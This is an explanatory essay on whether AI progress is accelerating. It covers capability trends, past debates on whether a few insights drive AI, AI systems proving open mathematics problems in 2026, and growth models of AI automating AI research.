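Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, beginning around the time reasoning models arrived, which suggests that one family of ideas changed the rate of progress. Progress stayed linear on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic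 worry, that people choose benchmarks to suit current models, so several indices could show the same acceleration without confirming each other.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks have to be scorable by computer, that few penalise mistakes, and that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. Such a bias would shift the whole curve without bending it if it were constant, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that it is growing, which would be more serious. In OpenAI's records of real internal work, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted.

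The companies' own indices differ on whether the pace of progress has changed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company credited one above-trend model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the public models alone would also fit a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no change in the rate. The unreleased models rule out a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. There are too few models to tell whether this was a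 faster trend, a burst or some of both.

### Are a few large insights still missing?

People have argued for years over how uneven innovation in AI is, because the answer affects whether one group could suddenly pull far ahead. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make an enormous difference. He argued that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build cities. Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements spread across many organisations, and he saw no reason for AI to be an exception.

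Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what to conclude from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It beat its predecessors with a simpler design and no human games to learn from. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple idea can replace a large body of accumulated knowledge, and Hanson replied that one board game is a poor guide to general intelligence. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson added that citations are about as unevenly distributed in machine learning as in other fields. This is only weak evidence against bursts in AI, because a paper's citations may not reflect how much it improved anything, and progress could be very uneven in every field.

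Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that a much better system normally follows a slightly worse one that was already valuable, because many people are competing to build such systems. In 2021, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky made forecasts to test part of their disagreement. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but both had considered the result improbable. Because he thought it about twice as likely as Christiano did, it only doubles the odds in favour of his view.

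The Transformer supports Yudkowsky on one point and Christiano on another. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it was worth more than all the other ideas they examined combined, which is the kind of unevenness Yudkowsky had in mind. But its benefits took years of growing computation to arrive, as Christiano would expect. Google researchers also published the design, and their competitors used it, so it gave nobody a decisive lead.

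The Median Group, a small research organisation, built an interactive model to forecast AI progress. It assumes that AI advances by accumulating fundamental insights, which it separates from growth in computing power. The model counts past insights by date, extends the rate of discovery into the future and combines this with a judgement about how far the field has already come. The forecast depends mostly on that judgement, which can't be derived from the list of past insights. Suppose researchers have had 100 insights in 80 years. If human-level AI takes 125, the remaining 25 will take another 20 years at the same pace, but if it takes 200, the remaining 100 will take another 80.

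The model also leaves out how large each idea was, as do the yearly counts of basic innovations. It requires separating an idea's contribution from that of computing power, which can't be done cleanly if the idea's value depends on scale.

Sutskever's distinction between scaling and research doesn't depend on the counting, but results in 2026 have not fit it well. He expected scaling up the same recipe to bring smaller gains than before. Pretraining then improved faster than at any time in OpenAI's published record, and the company credits both research and computing investment. The ages of scaling and research seem to overlap. This may be unavoidable because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, some ideas prove useful only in large models, and a few may even make small models worse. A very useful idea could already be published but seem unimpressive because nobody has yet tested it with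 enough computation.

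## Can AI supply the extra researchers?

If progress takes more and more researchers, AI systems might eventually do some of the work. Mathematics is the first field in which they have made many major discoveries, and in autumn 2026 they settled several famous problems within seven weeks. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratories and a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

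### Three results from one autumn

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It is about systems of equations in clock arithmetic, where counting returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. Each equation gives the difference between two unknowns. If values that satisfy every equation exist, they are easy to find, because choosing one unknown determines the ones linked to it. The conjecture says that if the best values satisfy only 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy even 1% can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), the first tangible progress toward a proof came from four papers, completed in January 2018, that got about halfway.

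OpenAI published a full proof on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results from the same unreleased model. People chose the problem and wrote the prompt, and the model found the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, said the proof used a "completely new bizarre code", according to the blog of her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*). After weeks of study with Khot and others, she described the code as the Hadamard code, a standard error-correcting code, with an added noise test. The AI had therefore built a new component for a type of argument that specialists already used.

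The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that even the best method for solving 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as the number of variables, n, grows. 3-SAT is a puzzle in which each condition lists up to three options, at least one of which must be true. OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like e^(n/√ln n). Leaving out constants, the exponent per variable falls only from 0.38 for a thousand variables to 0.27 for a million, so the result matters far more for theory than for software. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found its own refutation on the same day, 16 October, without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that month that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the main idea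 was fairly close to methods they already knew.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November 2026, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

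People contributed more to this result than to the other two. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Anthropic's model Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps.

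Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been sharing a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he wrote without AI, and others are still working through it. If it is correct, people would have solved the problem at about the same time even without AI.

### Easy problems or cheap attempts?

AI Impacts had earlier studied how long conjectures stay open, using conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. It estimated that half of notable conjectures are still open after about 100 years, with a roughly constant chance of a solution each year. At that rate, a conjecture has an 85% chance of lasting 24 years, as the Unique Games Conjecture did, and a 31% chance of lasting 167 years, as the Riemann hypothesis did. Neither had been open for an unusually long time. (The estimate is probably too long for conjectures in general, because people tend to forget the ones that someone settles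 quickly.)

The number of problems settled at once was much more unusual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the October release included results on 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking. At the old rate, mathematicians would have taken about 29 years to settle that many. Some of the results were only partial, such as a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The burst also looks more sudden than it was, because OpenAI tried one model on about 4,000 problems and published the results on a single day.

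One explanation is that many of these problems were easy and nobody had looked at them properly. In August, OpenAI announced ten major results that cost about $2,000 in total to find. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that two other models could also solve one of them once someone asked. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician got a publicly available model to reproduce another result, an OpenAI model's disproof in May of a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The original success may therefore have owed more to a wide search than to a smarter model. But knowing which problems a model can solve is a big advantage, since nobody has to waste attempts on the others.

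The other explanation is that attempts became cheap. Suppose a research group spends $500,000 on each attempt, and each has a 1% chance of success. Each success then costs $50 million on average. If an AI attempt costs $200 and has the same 1% chance, each success costs $20,000 on average, although the problems are just as hard.

The ease of making attempts probably explains more of the burst than neglect does. If the solved problems had stayed open mainly because they were neglected, famous ones should have been solved less often than obscure ones. The October release contained 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%, but it included 18% of the top 500. This comparison is rough because whoever compiled the ranking may have counted partial results more generously for famous problems.

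The hardest problems still take far more computing. The October results averaged about three hours of computing per solution. OpenAI's September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Even a thousand agents would have used 88,000 agent-hours. The October release also contained no answer to whether P equals NP, the most famous question in computer science, and Aaronson doubts that this was for lack of trying. Cotton-Barratt's explanation of logarithmic returns requires such a wide range of difficulty. If it applies here, ten times as much computing per problem would solve about the same number again, and a third batch of that size would take a hundred times as much.

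### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, before any of these three results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration criticising AI companies. They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding, which they said takes time and human interaction.

Understanding also affects how fast a field advances, because a proof helps later research mainly if somebody can reuse its ideas. Suppose a result takes ten years to find and another year for other researchers to understand. If AI finds it instantly, the process still takes a year, so AI speeds it up at most 11 times.

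The AI proofs have been hard to understand. Moshkovitz said she couldn't read the Unique Games paper without help from AI. Alpöge published only code because the machine-written draft of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he admits he is not yet an expert on Claude's parts of it. Even a computer-checked proof can come with a misleading explanation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a Cambridge study which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper. The code probably proves the result, but people who study the paper learn a different argument.

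However, people simplified some of these proofs quickly. Besides the shorter refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared five days after the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that it passed his computer checks. Within about three weeks, Moshkovitz was lecturing on the Unique Games proof, which an AI model had helped her study. Companies can also pay for explanations before they publish. Anthropic gave the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman its model's key idea for a faster solution to a classic problem called 3SUM, and paid them to write it up readably.

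All this depends on having enough people who can explain the proofs. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly before the October release. Nearly 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The sample wasn't random, but if even half that share of young mathematicians feel the same way, there may soon be fewer people to do this work.

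Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. For example, no one person can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over thousands of pages by many authors, yet mathematicians accept and use the result. This is a good answer to the demand that one person should understand a whole proof, but it doesn't help much with a proof that nobody understands even in part.

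### Can AI leave the existing framework?

Another objection is that AI speeds up work inside existing frameworks but doesn't create new ones. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) accepts that AI has solved long-standing problems but considers AI's ability to produce paradigm shifts unproven.

The best reply is that some of the proofs needed originality. As Jeannot himself notes, the AI disproved the Erdős conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. The Unique Games proof contains a new code. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seemed to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The proof may contain one, but nobody can say how much of it is new until people have studied it.

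Yet people had posed all of these problems, and a computer could check the answers. In Kuhn's terms this is puzzle-solving, however brilliant. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest to upsetting a framework, because hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer hold. A clearer test of whether AI can go beyond puzzle-solving would be whether researchers build their own work on concepts or questions that AI systems propose.

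### When extra effort leads to acceleration

AI could offset falling research productivity without any paradigm shifts. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that keeping economic growth steady for fifty years requires research effort to grow about 14-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, the same budget buys at least 16 times as much AI work after two years.

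Adding AI researchers speeds up only the work that AI can do. If AI did 90% of the work on each discovery instantly, discoveries would come at most ten times as fast, because people would still do the other 10% as slowly as before.

If AI does all the research on AI, its progress could feed on itself. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software and a company's stock of chips stays fixed. When A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L in the growth equation is proportional to A. Writing L = cA gives

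growth rate of A = θ c^λ A^(λ − (1 − φ))

The exponent is positive when λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, when λ/(1 − φ) exceeds 1. Growth then speeds up as A rises, because the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^((1 − φ) − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses a λ of 0.6 and a first doubling time of one year.

| 1 − φ | λ/(1 − φ) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
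|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 16.7 years | 2.8 years |

A small change in 1 − φ therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the difference takes several doublings to become large. In the first row, A would become infinite after about 15 years, which is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits to bend such a curve into an S-shape, but nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

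Published estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the American economy. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on AI software and concluded that the ratio could well be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If the true value is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%.

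AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) looks at a different source of feedback, which it calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Progress can speed up through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The model's simulations range from an explosion lasting months to one that fizzles out. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The forecasters say many of the model's inputs are guesses.

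### Experiments need computers

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and doubling their number doesn't double the supply of chips. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows total research effort when computing stays at its present level and both inputs start out equally important.

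| AI researchers (now = 1) | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even a million times as many researchers would at most double the research effort. They would soon run out of experiments to analyse, and any feedback from software alone would stop.

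Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in 2025 using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model it was about 2.6, which would leave plenty of room for acceleration. It fell to about zero in a second model, which accounts for the extra computing that experiments on the largest systems need as those systems grow. Ten years of data on four companies is too little to determine which model is right. The second seems more realistic for ideas like the Transformer, because their advantage grows with scale and small experiments would understate it.

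The estimates of λ/(1 − φ) share this problem. They come from years when computing grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been due to more chips.

Better research taste could stretch a limited supply of computing. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best human attempt on each task. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is good evidence that AI can choose experiments well, but weaker evidence that it can choose what to work on, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks.

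### Which questions would AI researchers pursue?

A million AI researchers would also contribute less than a million human researchers if the AIs all thought alike. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of leading models from four companies, in which the models' errors in chemistry and physics had pairwise correlations above 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging the answers of a hundred models reduces random error only as much as averaging those of 1.25 independent models.

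In the growth equation, this similarity would mean a lower λ. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.4 while 1 − φ stayed at 0.5, their ratio would drop from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress would slow instead of speeding up. Developers may be able to make AI researchers more varied by giving them different instructions or training, but copying one good model many times is much easier.

The evidence on whether AI narrows science is mixed. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers and found that the range of topics shrank as scientists adopted AI. Castellacci and colleagues add that AI adoption was associated with a 22% drop in engagement between scientists, and that work using AI moved towards areas with the most data. The AI users also received 4.84 times as many citations, which gives other scientists a strong incentive to follow them.

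AlphaFold2, the version of DeepMind's protein-structure system released in 2021, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins that already had a known structure with those that did not. After AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research grew more on the proteins without a known structure, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026). The two findings are compatible because many AI tools need large amounts of data and so draw scientists to subjects that already have it, whereas AlphaFold2 supplied missing data.

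The effect may also change as AI improves. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) models AI as a tool that fills gaps between things people already know. A moderately capable tool makes work near existing knowledge easier, so scientists do more incremental research. Only a very capable one makes distant questions worth pursuing. But in his model, more novel research doesn't necessarily lead to faster growth, because discoveries that lie far apart leave larger gaps between them, which are harder to fill.

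Bazzichi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for companies. In their model, AI first encourages firms to combine distant ideas, because that is where it helps most. But as AI does more of the research, competitors also innovate faster, so each new product has less time to earn money before another replaces it. Past a certain point, under some conditions, firms return to safer, incremental work. Both models could be right, since university scientists, unlike companies, don't depend on a product staying profitable.
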